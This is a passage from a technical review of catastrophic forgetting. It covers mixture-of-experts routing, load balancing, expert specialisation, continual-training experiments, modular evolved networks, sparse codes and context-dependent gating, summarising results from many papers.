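$$\alpha\,n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\bar p_i$$

where *n* is the number of experts, *f* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, *p* with a bar is the average probability the router gives it, and *α* sets the strength. With four experts and one choice per token, the sum times *n* is 1 if the router spreads tokens and probabilities evenly, and 4 if it sends every token to the same expert with certainty. Some newer models balance the load without this term. In a model with a billion parameters, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found the tightest balance with a router that has no trained weights at all and follows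 the average inputs of each expert. It cost 2.6% in training perplexity compared with a learned router that also did without a balancing loss.

The sparse layer isolates only some of the model's parameters from any one token:

| Parameters | Effect of one token's error |
|---|---|
| Experts that the router did not choose | No gradient |
| Experts that it chose | Gradient scaled by the expert's weight in the sum |
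| Shared experts, which some models run for every token | Gradient from every token |
| Router | Gradient from every token; the balancing loss reaches the rows of unchosen experts too |
| Attention, embeddings, normalisation, output layer | Gradient from every token |

Even the protection described in the first row is weaker than it seems, because each training step combines the gradients of many tokens. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used about 2.1 million tokens per step. One of their designs routes each token to three of 31 experts, so with an even load every expert receives about 200,000 tokens per step. Training on a new task therefore changes an expert little only if the router sends it few of the new tokens, which the load-balancing loss discourages.

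Freezing parameters ensures that training on new data cannot change them. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) describes training the open model OLMoE on 800 million tokens of new languages. Updating only selected experts largely preserved the model's grammar scores in languages it had learned earlier, whereas updating the whole model lowered them substantially. The comparison does not separate the effect of choosing those experts from the effect of training fewer weights.

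### What routing can achieve in theory

In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove that routing can nearly eliminate forgetting under idealised conditions. Like Evron and colleagues, they study linear regression with more weights than examples. In each round, one task arrives at random from a fixed pool, the router sends all its data to a single expert, and only that expert changes. Every task's data include a distinctive signal that the router can detect.

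The router trains on two terms. A locality term multiplies each expert's probability by the distance its weights have just moved, which favours sending a task to an expert that already nearly solves it. The other term is a load-balancing loss. If there are sufficiently more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task after an exploration period and then stops changing. Let *T* be the length of that period. At any later round *t*, the expected forgetting is

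$$F_t=\frac{T-1}{t-1}\,F_T$$

If exploration lasts 100 rounds, forgetting after 1,000 rounds is about a tenth of its value at round 100. Forgetting is averaged over rounds, so it falls as undamaged rounds are added, even though the damage from exploration remains.

When there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert handles a group of similar tasks, and forgetting converges to a small constant that depends on how much the tasks within a group differ. A single model's forgetting depends on how much all the tasks differ, so routing helps most when the tasks are varied.

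These results require the router to stop learning at the right time. Li and colleagues add random noise to the router's scores so that it tries different experts. The sizes of the noise and of the gaps between scores depend on *σ*, a measure of how much the tasks vary:

| Quantity | Order of magnitude | If *σ* is 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between experts for different tasks | *σ*^0.75 | 0.18 |
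| Noise | *σ*^1.25 | 0.06 |
| Score gap between experts for the same task | *σ*^1.75 | 0.02 |

The noise is large enough to spread a task over all the experts that have learned it, but too small to send it to one that has not. But once the experts have converged, their weights stop changing, so the locality term is zero and only the balancing term still changes the router. Further training shrinks all the gaps to the smallest size in the table. The noise then determines where tasks go, and they reach the wrong experts.

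Adding experts does not fix this, and it lengthens exploration, which takes about as many rounds as the number of experts divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, exploration takes about 50 rounds with five experts and 200 with twenty. In a simulation with six tasks in three groups, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning, but fluctuated widely when the router kept learning. Twenty experts took longer to settle than ten and performed no better. Small image classifiers showed the same pattern.

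The proof omits much of what makes language models forget. It assumes that tasks recur, that the router makes one decision per task, and that there are no shared layers before or after the experts.

### Why one routing decision mixes several signals

A router that decides token by token may not separate tasks at all. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the router's input. Each attention head gathers different information from the text, but the model combines the heads' results into one list of numbers for each token, and the router must choose experts based on that list.

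Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on this list in the open model Qwen3-0.6B, using one dataset of opinions in Chinese microblogs and another of statements about American monetary policy. The probes recovered four features well above chance: the dataset, the opinion expressed, the token's frequency and its position in the text. The directions they used for different features barely overlapped, so the features were separable. When Chen and colleagues replaced one head's part of the list with its average, accuracy dropped mainly for certain features. Each feature depended largely on a few heads, which differed from feature to feature.

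They call a combination of values, such as a rare token near the start of a hawkish statement, a composition. Tokens with the same composition produced gradients in much the same direction, while the average gradients of different compositions were nearly at right angles. If a router sends many compositions to one expert, a single update cannot suit them all. To measure the mixing on a route, meaning the expert or set of experts that the router selects, they calculate an effective composition number:

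$$N_{\text{eff}}(r)=\frac{1}{\sum_c p(c\mid r)^2}$$

where *p* is the share of composition *c* among the old-task tokens on route *r*. Four equally common compositions give 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one composition makes up 70% of the tokens and three others 10% each, the number is only 1.9.

The effective composition number limits how much an update can spare by luck. If it happens to suit *m* compositions, the share of old tokens outside them is at least

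$$1-\sqrt{\frac{m}{N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

When four compositions are equally common, this guarantees that at least half the tokens lie outside any one of them, and the true share is three-quarters. Chen and colleagues then prove that more mixing makes a route more vulnerable, but they assume that an update is likely to harm the compositions it does not suit. Orthogonal gradients do not imply this, because they make the first-order term of the Taylor expansion zero, so any harm would have to come from curvature.

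The measurements fit their account. The number stayed well above 1 in every MoE layer, and routes with higher numbers showed larger increases in old-task loss after training on a new task. This is a correlation, and the routes may also differ in other ways.

An MH-MoE layer splits the router's input into slices, gives each slice its own router and small set of experts, and adds up the results. With eight slices and four experts per slice, choosing one expert for each slice allows 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations from 32 experts. In a standard transformer, the slices match the attention heads only loosely, because another weight matrix mixes the heads before the feed-forward layer.

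Chen and colleagues tested this on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes classification, summarisation, Python code and arithmetic. They froze the pretrained model and trained only LoRA experts and routers. LoRAMoE, the ordinary mixture baseline, used the whole input to select one of four such experts. Chen and colleagues averaged backward transfer (BWT) over all eight tasks, including the last, so the reported losses are an eighth smaller than under the usual definition.

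| Method | 0.6B: final score | 0.6B: BWT | 8B: final score | 8B: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on every task | 29.5 | −19.0 | 54.0 | −7.3 |
| LoRAMoE | 37.8 | −11.2 | 55.1 | −5.5 |
| O-LoRA | 43.4 | −8.1 | 56.7 | −5.4 |
| MH-MoE | 46.7 | −4.5 | 56.9 | −5.1 |

With separate routing, the small model forgot less than half as much as it did with the ordinary mixture. Part of that gain came from having more routes. When Chen and colleagues gave LoRAMoE 26 experts and used five at a time, which allows 65,780 combinations, its BWT improved to −9.3 with a similar number of parameters. The remaining 4.8-point difference is evidence that separate routing itself helps. But most of the difference in final scores came from one task, the monetary policy statements, on which MH-MoE scored 67.3 and the enlarged LoRAMoE 40.5. Their averages on the other seven tasks were nearly equal, at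 43.8 and 43.4.

The evidence from the 8B model is much weaker. Separate routing improved BWT by only 0.4 points, and O-LoRA, which has no router, did almost as well. Without repeated runs, a difference this small could be due to chance. MH-MoE's score also depended on the number of slices. It scored 56.9 with 16 slices, but between 52.6 and 54.5 with two, four or eight, which was below the ordinary mixture.

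One reason may be that the larger model forgot less to begin with, since even a single adapter lost only 7.3 points. A bigger frozen model might already represent the tasks so distinctly that small changes to the adapters rarely interfere. Yet about five points of forgetting remained with all three of the better methods. If mixed routes were the main cause at this scale, MH-MoE should have removed a good part of it. The small model also trained for two passes per task and the large one for five, so size is not the only possible explanation.

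The pretrained model stayed frozen, so these figures exclude any damage from changes to attention or other shared layers. They support the claim that mixed routing inputs cause forgetting among the experts of a small model, but they do not show how much this matters in a large MoE whose weights all continue to train.

### Continued training of a whole model

Thérien and colleagues trained all the weights in four MoE models and an ordinary dense model, in which every token uses all the weights. They pretrained the models on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then continued training on 200 billion tokens of German text or computer code. Each MoE used about 500 million of its 2 billion parameters for each token, while the dense model had 570 million parameters. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text.

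| Continued training | Dense model | MoE models |
|---|---|---|
| German, with 40% replay | 0.066 | 0.037 to 0.042 |
| Code, with 30% replay | 0.059 | 0.044 to 0.050 |

The MoE models forgot somewhat less, which Thérien and colleagues think is likely due to their larger total number of parameters rather than to routing. Replay reduced forgetting far more. Without it, German training raised the best MoE's English loss by 1.055, nearly tripling its perplexity. With replay, the loss rose by only 0.037. Sparse routing therefore cannot replace replay when the whole model keeps learning. With replay, this MoE ended with the same average loss on English and German as one trained on both together from the start, using a third of the compute needed to train again.

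Continued training could also disrupt routing. When training on the German text began, models with a load-balancing loss sent too many tokens to some experts, but they recovered within 500 steps, even without replay. In models that balance the load by solving an explicit assignment problem, routing barely changed. The model without replay still forgot a great deal despite having well-balanced experts, so an even load does not show that a model has retained what it learned earlier.

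Thérien and colleagues then compared the routing of English text before and after continued training. Without replay, the share of unchanged routing decisions was 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with 40% replay. Decisions changed most in the first few layers, the only ones where tokens noticeably stopped going to their usual experts. They suggest that large changes in early layers may contribute to forgetting, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had found most of the damage in the later layers of image classifiers. The evidence for the early layers is only a correlation. The attention layers and experts changed at the same time, and a router can route an old token differently because the router's input has changed, even if its weights have not.

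### When the router sends old inputs elsewhere

Routing can cause forgetting even if every old expert stays frozen. Some systems add experts for each new task, and the router scores these alongside the old ones. Suppose an old expert has the highest score, 2, for a token from an earlier task. If a new expert gets 2.5 for the same token, the router picks the new expert instead. This resembles setting the switch wrongly in the two-weight model.

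*On Token's Dilemma* (2026) found this drift in models that handle images and text. It attributes the drift to tokens in the new training data that resemble old ones or could belong to either task. A new expert learns little from these tokens, but training on them causes the router to send it old tokens later. Steering the ambiguous tokens away from the new experts and separating the routing scores of old and new experts reduced forgetting by 12% compared with other methods. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also preserves the routing of earlier classes while new experts learn. *LEGO* pushes new-domain tokens toward the added experts and limits changes to the existing ones.

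Preserving the old routing can also help when no experts are added. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Moonlight-16B-A3B, an open MoE model, on 20,000 mathematics examples. They recorded which experts the original router preferred for each question and answer, then added a bonus for those experts to the router's scores during training. The router could still learn and chose experts for each token separately. They removed the bonus before testing.

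| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint on routing | 29.4% | 15.7% |
| Load-balancing loss | 31.9% | 15.0% |
| Bonus for the original experts | 45.8% | 19.5% |

Three other ways of keeping the router near its original state worked about as well, but forcing all the tokens of a question or answer through its preferred experts sharply reduced performance. That test prevented the router from choosing experts for each token, so it does not show that freezing an ordinary router would also reduce performance. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the gentle constraint again beat the load-balancing loss, but its advantage over unconstrained training depended on the model.

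Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026) designed *CP-MoE* to steer new tasks towards suitable experts instead of preserving old routes. They add eight LoRA experts to a frozen Llama-2-7B. When a task arrives, they train a temporary expert on 10,000 tokens and measure how similar its activity is to that of each permanent expert, on a scale from 0 to 1. They add 0.2 times this similarity to each expert's router score. The short training also shows which weights matter for the task, and the method keeps these importance values when it discards the temporary expert. After the task, it adds them to a penalty on later changes, which gives more protection to the experts that were most similar to the temporary one.

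The steering is mild. A difference of 0.2 in score changes the odds between two experts by at most 22%. An ablation on eight language tasks, averaged over five runs, shows which part of the method reduced forgetting:

| Version | Average final score | Forgetting in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 48.5 | 2.28 |
| Weight penalty only | 50.4 | 0.76 |
| Weight penalty and steering | 51.0 | 0.86 |

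The weight penalty accounts for the whole reduction in forgetting. Steering added about half a point to the final score, which is within the variation between runs. The similarity measure was still useful, because forgetting rose to 1.64 when the penalty protected all experts equally.

CP-MoE also lost little to forgetting on a series of visual question-answering tasks, 0.35 points compared with 1.77 for an earlier mixture-of-experts model. On the language tasks, its main advantage was on seven tasks not used in its training, where it scored about 2 points above the next best method. O-LoRA or versions of GainLoRA had less forgetting than CP-MoE in both orders of the language tasks.

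Removing the load-balancing loss from CP-MoE lowered its final score from 50.8 to 46.0 and raised forgetting from 0.62 to 2.08. CP-MoE starts with new experts and a new router, so it has no earlier division of labour to preserve, and without a balancing loss it leaves some experts almost unused. By contrast, load balancing did much worse than keeping the original routing in Moonlight, whose router had already learned during pretraining which experts to use together. Even there, load balancing did slightly better on mathematics than no constraint.

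## Whether experts divide the work by subject

Routing protects old knowledge only if different tasks use different experts. MoE training does not usually require experts to divide the work by subject, so researchers have had to check whether they do.

### Modularity and forgetting in evolved networks

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether more modular networks forget less. Their simulated animals had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. Each animal met four foods in summer and four others in winter, two of them poisonous in each season. Each season lasted five days and each animal lived three years, so an animal that forgot the summer foods over the winter had to learn them again. The poisonous foods changed from one life to the next, so animals could not inherit the answers.

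A small network controlled each animal. It had one input for each food, two more for reward and punishment, and one output that determined whether the animal ate. Over 20,000 generations, an evolutionary algorithm copied the better networks with random changes to their wiring. The connections also changed during an animal's life as it learned, and special neurons could raise or lower the learning rate of particular connections, which is called neuromodulation.

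In half the experiments, selection depended on performance alone. In the other half, it also favoured networks with fewer connections, a selection pressure that had produced modules in earlier work. The modularity score *Q* is higher when connections run mostly within clusters of units rather than between them. A perfect performance score is 1, and an animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

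| Median result | Selected for performance | Selected for performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity *Q* | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Performance with learning erased after each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Performance without neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The networks with fewer connections learned more and forgot a smaller share of it. When Ellefsen and colleagues erased everything the animals had learned at the end of each season, the advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from remembering. Erasure also raised the other networks' performance from 0.78 to 0.91, probably because old associations had been interfering with new ones.

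Without neuromodulation, sparse wiring made almost no difference. A modular network therefore needed a way to stop learning in one part while another part learned. Similarly, a modular language model needs a router or a freezing rule to keep updates out of the wrong experts.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of modularity. *Q* rose only slightly, while the number of connections fell by more than half, and Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that sparsity itself reduced forgetting. The summer and winter foods also had separate inputs, which made the task obvious, so evolution only had to keep two pathways apart. *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) used photographs to test another way of encouraging modules, but modularity rose only from 0.187 to 0.204, and the study mainly tested how fast the network learned new categories rather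 than how well it remembered old ones.

### Learned modules and collapse

In an MoE model, gradient descent has to find how to divide the work among the experts. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) measured how well it does this on artificial data for which they knew the correct division. In the simplest version, each example contained two numbers and a label naming a rule. Each rule had two constants, and it multiplied each number by one of them and added the results. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had one module per rule.

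The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds. A monolithic network received the numbers and the rule label together. In a standard modular network, every module produced an answer and a confidence, and the confidences set how much each answer counted. A third kind chose its modules using only the rule label, not the numbers. In the fourth, they assigned one module to each rule by hand, which gave perfect specialisation.

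The perfectly specialised networks usually performed best, and their advantage was clearest when there were many rules. Standard modular networks generally beat monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, a monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better.

Part of the problem was collapse, in which a few modules take most or all of the work and the others go unused, as happened to most of the vowel experts in 1991. Mittal and colleagues measured its worst case as

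$$1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where *R* is the number of modules and *p*(*m*) is module *m*'s share of the work. The value is 0 if all the modules work equally and 1 if any module is never used. A separate score measures how much the choice of module depends on the rule *r*:

$$1-\frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r}p(m,r)\,\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

This is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 for none. With four equally common rules and four modules, the two scores separate these cases:

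| Division of work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules take one rule each, one takes two, one is unused | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module takes every rule | 1 | 1 |

A load-balancing loss discourages the last two arrangements, but it does not favour the first over the second, because the load is even in both. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough to make modules specialise.

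Both scores got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from the rule label alone helped a little, but those networks were still far from perfect specialisation. Since a modular network could represent a perfect division of the work, training must have failed to find it. Mittal and colleagues mixed all the rules in training, so they did not measure forgetting.

### What experts in language models respond to

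Load balancing keeps most of a language model's experts in use, but different subjects may still depend on the same few. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this overlap in three open MoE models. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine areas and compared the lists of top experts for each area. For each pair of areas, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The result averaged about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts would score 0.78 if they shared seven and 1 if they shared all eight.

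The researchers call this small group of experts a standing committee, and found that it received most of the routing weight in every area. This differs from collapse because the other experts still work, and seem to handle more specialised knowledge. The overlap may be exaggerated because, by default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may be much the same in every subject, even if the router treats the rest of the question differently.

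Individual experts do not correspond neatly to subjects either. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's activity using a few features from a large set, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of those features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert devoted to one subject would have all its features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than random assignment would make them, but each handles many narrow, largely unrelated topics.

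Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce this arrangement. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without much confusion, because the expert seldom has to process both at once. Second, a small batch of text may cover only a few subjects, so load balancing, which spreads the batch's tokens evenly across experts, can send each subject to many of them.

If the first reason is right, an arrangement that works well in use may work poorly for learning in sequence. Putting poetry and tax law in the same expert does little harm while the model processes one or the other, but later training on tax law could alter the expert that the model also uses for poetry. This is an inference, since Lasy and colleagues did not test forgetting, but it fits the link Chen and colleagues found between mixed routes and forgetting.

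### Training experts to divide by subject

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed pretraining in *EMO* so that groups of experts would specialise in subjects. Other developers assign experts to subjects in advance, which requires labels for the training text. Most documents stay on one subject, so EMO instead restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts.

To form the pool, the router calculates its usual probabilities for every token, averages them over the document and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages. Each token then chooses its experts from that pool. Suppose there are four experts, the pool has room for two, and each token uses one:

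| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Second token | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Third token | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 23% | 10% |

The document's pool contains experts 1 and 2, so the third token, which would normally go to expert 3, has to use expert 2. Another document can have a different pool, so text on similar subjects can come to use similar experts without anyone labeling the subjects.

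This rule conflicts with ordinary load balancing, which computes its loss separately on each device, over only a few documents. When a document uses only a quarter of the experts, the load looks badly unbalanced, and the loss pushes the document's tokens towards the other experts. This made training unstable in EMO. Wang, Bhagia and Min solved the problem by counting how often each expert is used across all devices. Over that many documents, the load can be balanced even though each document uses only a few experts.

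The pool size also had to vary during training. A model trained with pools of 32 experts worked well with 32 but less well with other numbers. On MMLU, it scored 36.6% with 32 experts and 33.6% with all of them. Choosing a random pool size for each document, from eight experts to all of them, raised those scores to 37.0% and 38.1%.

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about a billion of them for each token. Each of its MoE layers has 128 experts, including one that every token uses. The researchers trained it and an ordinary MoE of the same design on a trillion tokens. With all experts available, EMO scored higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests. The pool rule therefore seems to lower scores slightly overall.

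For each subject, they then kept the experts that the router used most and deleted the rest. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy on questions from MMLU and a harder version of it.

| Experts kept | EMO | Ordinary MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 12.5% | 3 points | 15 points |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a loss of 15 points brings the ordinary model close to guessing. EMO kept its advantage when the experts were chosen in different ways, and a single test question with worked examples was enough to choose them well. These averages leave out a miscellaneous category, on which EMO's small subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since general questions need experts from many groups.

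When tokens were grouped by the experts the router tended to select for them, the ordinary model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions and definite articles. EMO's groups included health, American politics, and film and book reviews. In EMO's later layers, the patterns of expert use for most pairs of subjects had a similarity below 0.4, compared with more than 0.6 in the ordinary model. The early layers of both models showed little division by subject.

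*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that experts remained generalists under ordinary training but concentrated on particular kinds of text when the training encouraged it. It may also be possible to add some of this structure to an existing model. Wang, Bhagia and Min applied the pool rule to the ordinary MoE only during a final 50 billion tokens of training, and compared its MMLU scores with those of EMO:

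| Experts kept | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

These experiments show that a model can handle one subject without most of its experts, but none of them trains a model on one subject after another and measures what it forgets. In the closest test, Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned a 32-expert subset by itself and put the updated experts back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the separate subset did. They describe the trial as preliminary and do not report whether performance on other subjects got worse. It might have, because subjects can share experts in EMO too.

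### Important neurons inside mixed experts

Evidence about routing shows which experts receive a subject's tokens, which is different from what the experts do with them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures separately the tokens an expert receives and the tokens that its output makes more likely. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, look inside the experts, at the individual neurons (hidden units) that each contains. They score a neuron's importance for a set of texts as

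$$I=\lVert w\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\,a_t)^2}$$

where *a* is the neuron's activity on token *t*, *p* is the weight that the router gives its expert (zero if the expert is not chosen), and *w* is the list of weights through which the neuron affects the expert's output. A neuron scores highly if it makes large contributions to the layer's output on those texts.

They applied this to six models and nine groups of text, covering conversation, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. Every subject except code appeared both as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions. For each group they took two separate samples of 64 documents and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each sample. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Randomly selected sets would share about 6.25%.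 The neurons divide clearly by subject, but also by format, because ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only about 35% on average, over several selection rates.

Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample of text. The overlap between groups rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so some sharing comes from common words. But samples from the same group still shared 37 to 43 percentage points more of their neurons than samples from different groups, so the same word can activate different neurons in a medical text and in a computer program.

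Disabling these neurons showed that the models depend on them. Without the top 10% for code, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. Disabling the top 10% for mathematics reduced scores on a school mathematics test to about 1% or less, whereas disabling a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score on any test by more than 16 points. Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on the subject whose neurons they had disabled, so the results do not show how much performance on other subjects depended on the same neurons.

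The important neurons are spread unevenly across more than a few experts. The researchers examined the neurons selected for only one group of texts. They call an expert enriched for a group if it holds significantly more of that group's neurons than its share of all such neurons would predict.

| Model | Enriched experts, as a share of all experts | Share of the group's own neurons they hold | Share of the group's routing they receive | Share of other groups' routing they receive |
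|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 32% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 36% | 16% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 27% | 23% |

These figures help to explain why researchers disagree about specialisation. The router sends text on a given subject to certain experts more often, but those experts also process text on other subjects, and much of the subject's text goes to other experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B was also one of the models in which Wang, Xu and colleagues found the same top experts in nearly every area. Zhou and colleagues measured routing over whole documents instead of at the last token, which may account for some of the difference.

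An expert's contents can change even when routing is stable. Zhou and colleagues compared saved versions of OLMoE from different points in pretraining. In more than 200 cases, each covering one kind of text in one layer, at most 5% of the routing load moved between two versions, but the ranking of neurons by importance changed considerably. Pretraining mixes different kinds of text, so this comparison does not measure forgetting. But a researcher who checks only whether old text still reaches the same experts could miss large changes inside them.

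The table suggests that freezing whole experts would protect a subject only partly. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues did not freeze anything. For example, protecting medical questions in Qwen3-30B-A3B by freezing their enriched experts would mean freezing about 16% of all experts. If the averages hold, about 17% of the neurons important only for those questions would lie in other experts, where new training could still change them. The frozen experts would also handle about 14% of the routing for other kinds of text, and could no longer adapt to them. Each further subject would require freezing more experts, leaving less of the model able to learn.

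Freezing individual neurons would be more precise but have similar problems. Even two samples from the same group differed in 26% to 42% of their top neurons, so a list from one sample would miss many that are important for another. Some of the frozen neurons would also matter for other subjects. Freezing whole experts might work better in a model like EMO, whose subjects overlap less, but Wang, Bhagia and Min did not test this.

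## Activating and updating only a few units or memory slots

Modules can be much smaller than experts. If each input activates only a few hidden units, or reads only a few slots of a large memory, training on that input needs to change only the weights attached to those units or slots.

### Why sparse codes overlap less

Suppose two inputs each activate *k* of a layer's *N* units at random. Each unit active for the first input has a *k*/*N* chance of being active for the second, so the two inputs share *k*²/*N* active units on average.

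| Active units out of 1,000 | Average number shared | Share of each set |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

The difference is larger for the weights between two such layers, because a weight has a gradient of zero if the unit at either end is off. Two random inputs share about 62,500 of the million weights when each layer has 500 active units, but only about six when each has 50. Real inputs can overlap more than random ones, because a useful network gives similar inputs similar codes. Two closely related tasks can therefore still interfere in a very sparse network.

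The cerebellar model articulation controller, an early design that James Albus proposed in 1975 for controlling robots, fixes in advance which inputs share weights. It lays several overlapping grids over the range of possible inputs. Each grid cell stores a weight, and the output is the sum of the weights in the cells that contain the input. Training changes only those weights. Suppose the input is a single number and there are two grids with cells four units wide, the second shifted by two. An input of 5 falls in the cells 4–8 and 2–6. An input of 7 shares only the cell 4–8, so training on 5 changes the output for 7 half as much as the output for 5. An input of 9 shares neither cell, so its output stays the same. But each extra input variable multiplies the number of cells, which makes this kind of local coding impractical for inputs such as photographs.

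French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, instead trained an ordinary network to develop sparser codes. He argued that overlap between hidden-layer patterns directly causes forgetting. He measured overlap by averaging the smaller of the two activations at each unit. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

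His method, activation sharpening, raises the activity *A* of the *k* most active units and lowers that of the rest:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A+\alpha(1-A)\ \text{ for the top } k,\qquad A_{\text{new}}=A-\alpha A\ \text{ for the others}$$

With *α* at 0.2, the value French used, an activity of 0.6 rises to 0.68 in a top-*k* unit, and an activity of 0.4 falls to 0.32 in any other unit. The training program treats these differences as errors, adjusts the weights below the hidden layer to reduce them, and then takes an ordinary training step.

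French trained a network with eight hidden units on 11 associations and then on one more. He counted how many passes it needed to relearn one of the first 11, averaged over 20 runs:

| Units sharpened | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

With eight units, making one highly active allows only eight distinct patterns, too few for 11 associations, while making two highly active allows 28. With four highly active, random patterns share two active units on average. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives enough patterns. He expected the method to weaken generalisation but did not measure this. Sharpening later proved ineffective on large data sets, where so few active units could not provide enough different patterns.

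### Switching off most units for each task

In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) describe context-dependent gating, which picks 80% of the hidden units at random for each task and switches them off whenever the network works on that task. The method resembles the masks of PackNet and HAT, but it does not learn the masks or reserve any weights, so training on later tasks can overwrite weights used by earlier ones wherever their active units overlap.

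In "Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization" (2018), Masse, Grant and Freedman trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units each on 100 tasks in turn. Each task was digit recognition with the pixels in a different order. They also combined gating with a weight penalty, either elastic weight consolidation or synaptic intelligence, which estimates each weight's importance during training.

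| Method | Average accuracy after 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.1% |
| Gating | 61.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.8% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 82.3% |
| Synaptic intelligence, with the task label as an extra input | 89.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence and gating | 95.4% |

Gating alone kept average accuracy at 97.1% after ten tasks, but it later broke down, possibly because tasks increasingly shared weights. A weight between the two hidden layers is used only when the units at both ends are on, which happens in 4% of tasks. After ten tasks, most of these weights have been used in at most one task, but after 100, each has been used in four on average. Weights from the input to the first hidden layer have a gated unit at only one end, so after 100 tasks each has been used in 20 on average.

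The weight penalty protects weights that tasks share, but on its own it makes the network's weights harder to change with each new task. Gating leaves many weights that matter little to earlier tasks free to change. When the network learned the 100th task, adding gating to synaptic intelligence let the weights between the hidden layers move nearly seven times as far, while their movement scaled by importance fell by more than 80%. After 500 tasks, average accuracy was 90.7% with both methods and 54.9% with synaptic intelligence alone.

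The results were similar when Masse and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes that all used the same ten outputs. Gating alone reached 28.1% accuracy, synaptic intelligence alone 12.3%, and the two together 50.7%. Networks that started each task afresh and did not have to retain it set the ceiling at 56.5%. However, giving the network the task label as an ordinary input raised synaptic intelligence alone to 42.7%, so much of the improvement probably came from information about which classes the ten outputs stood for.

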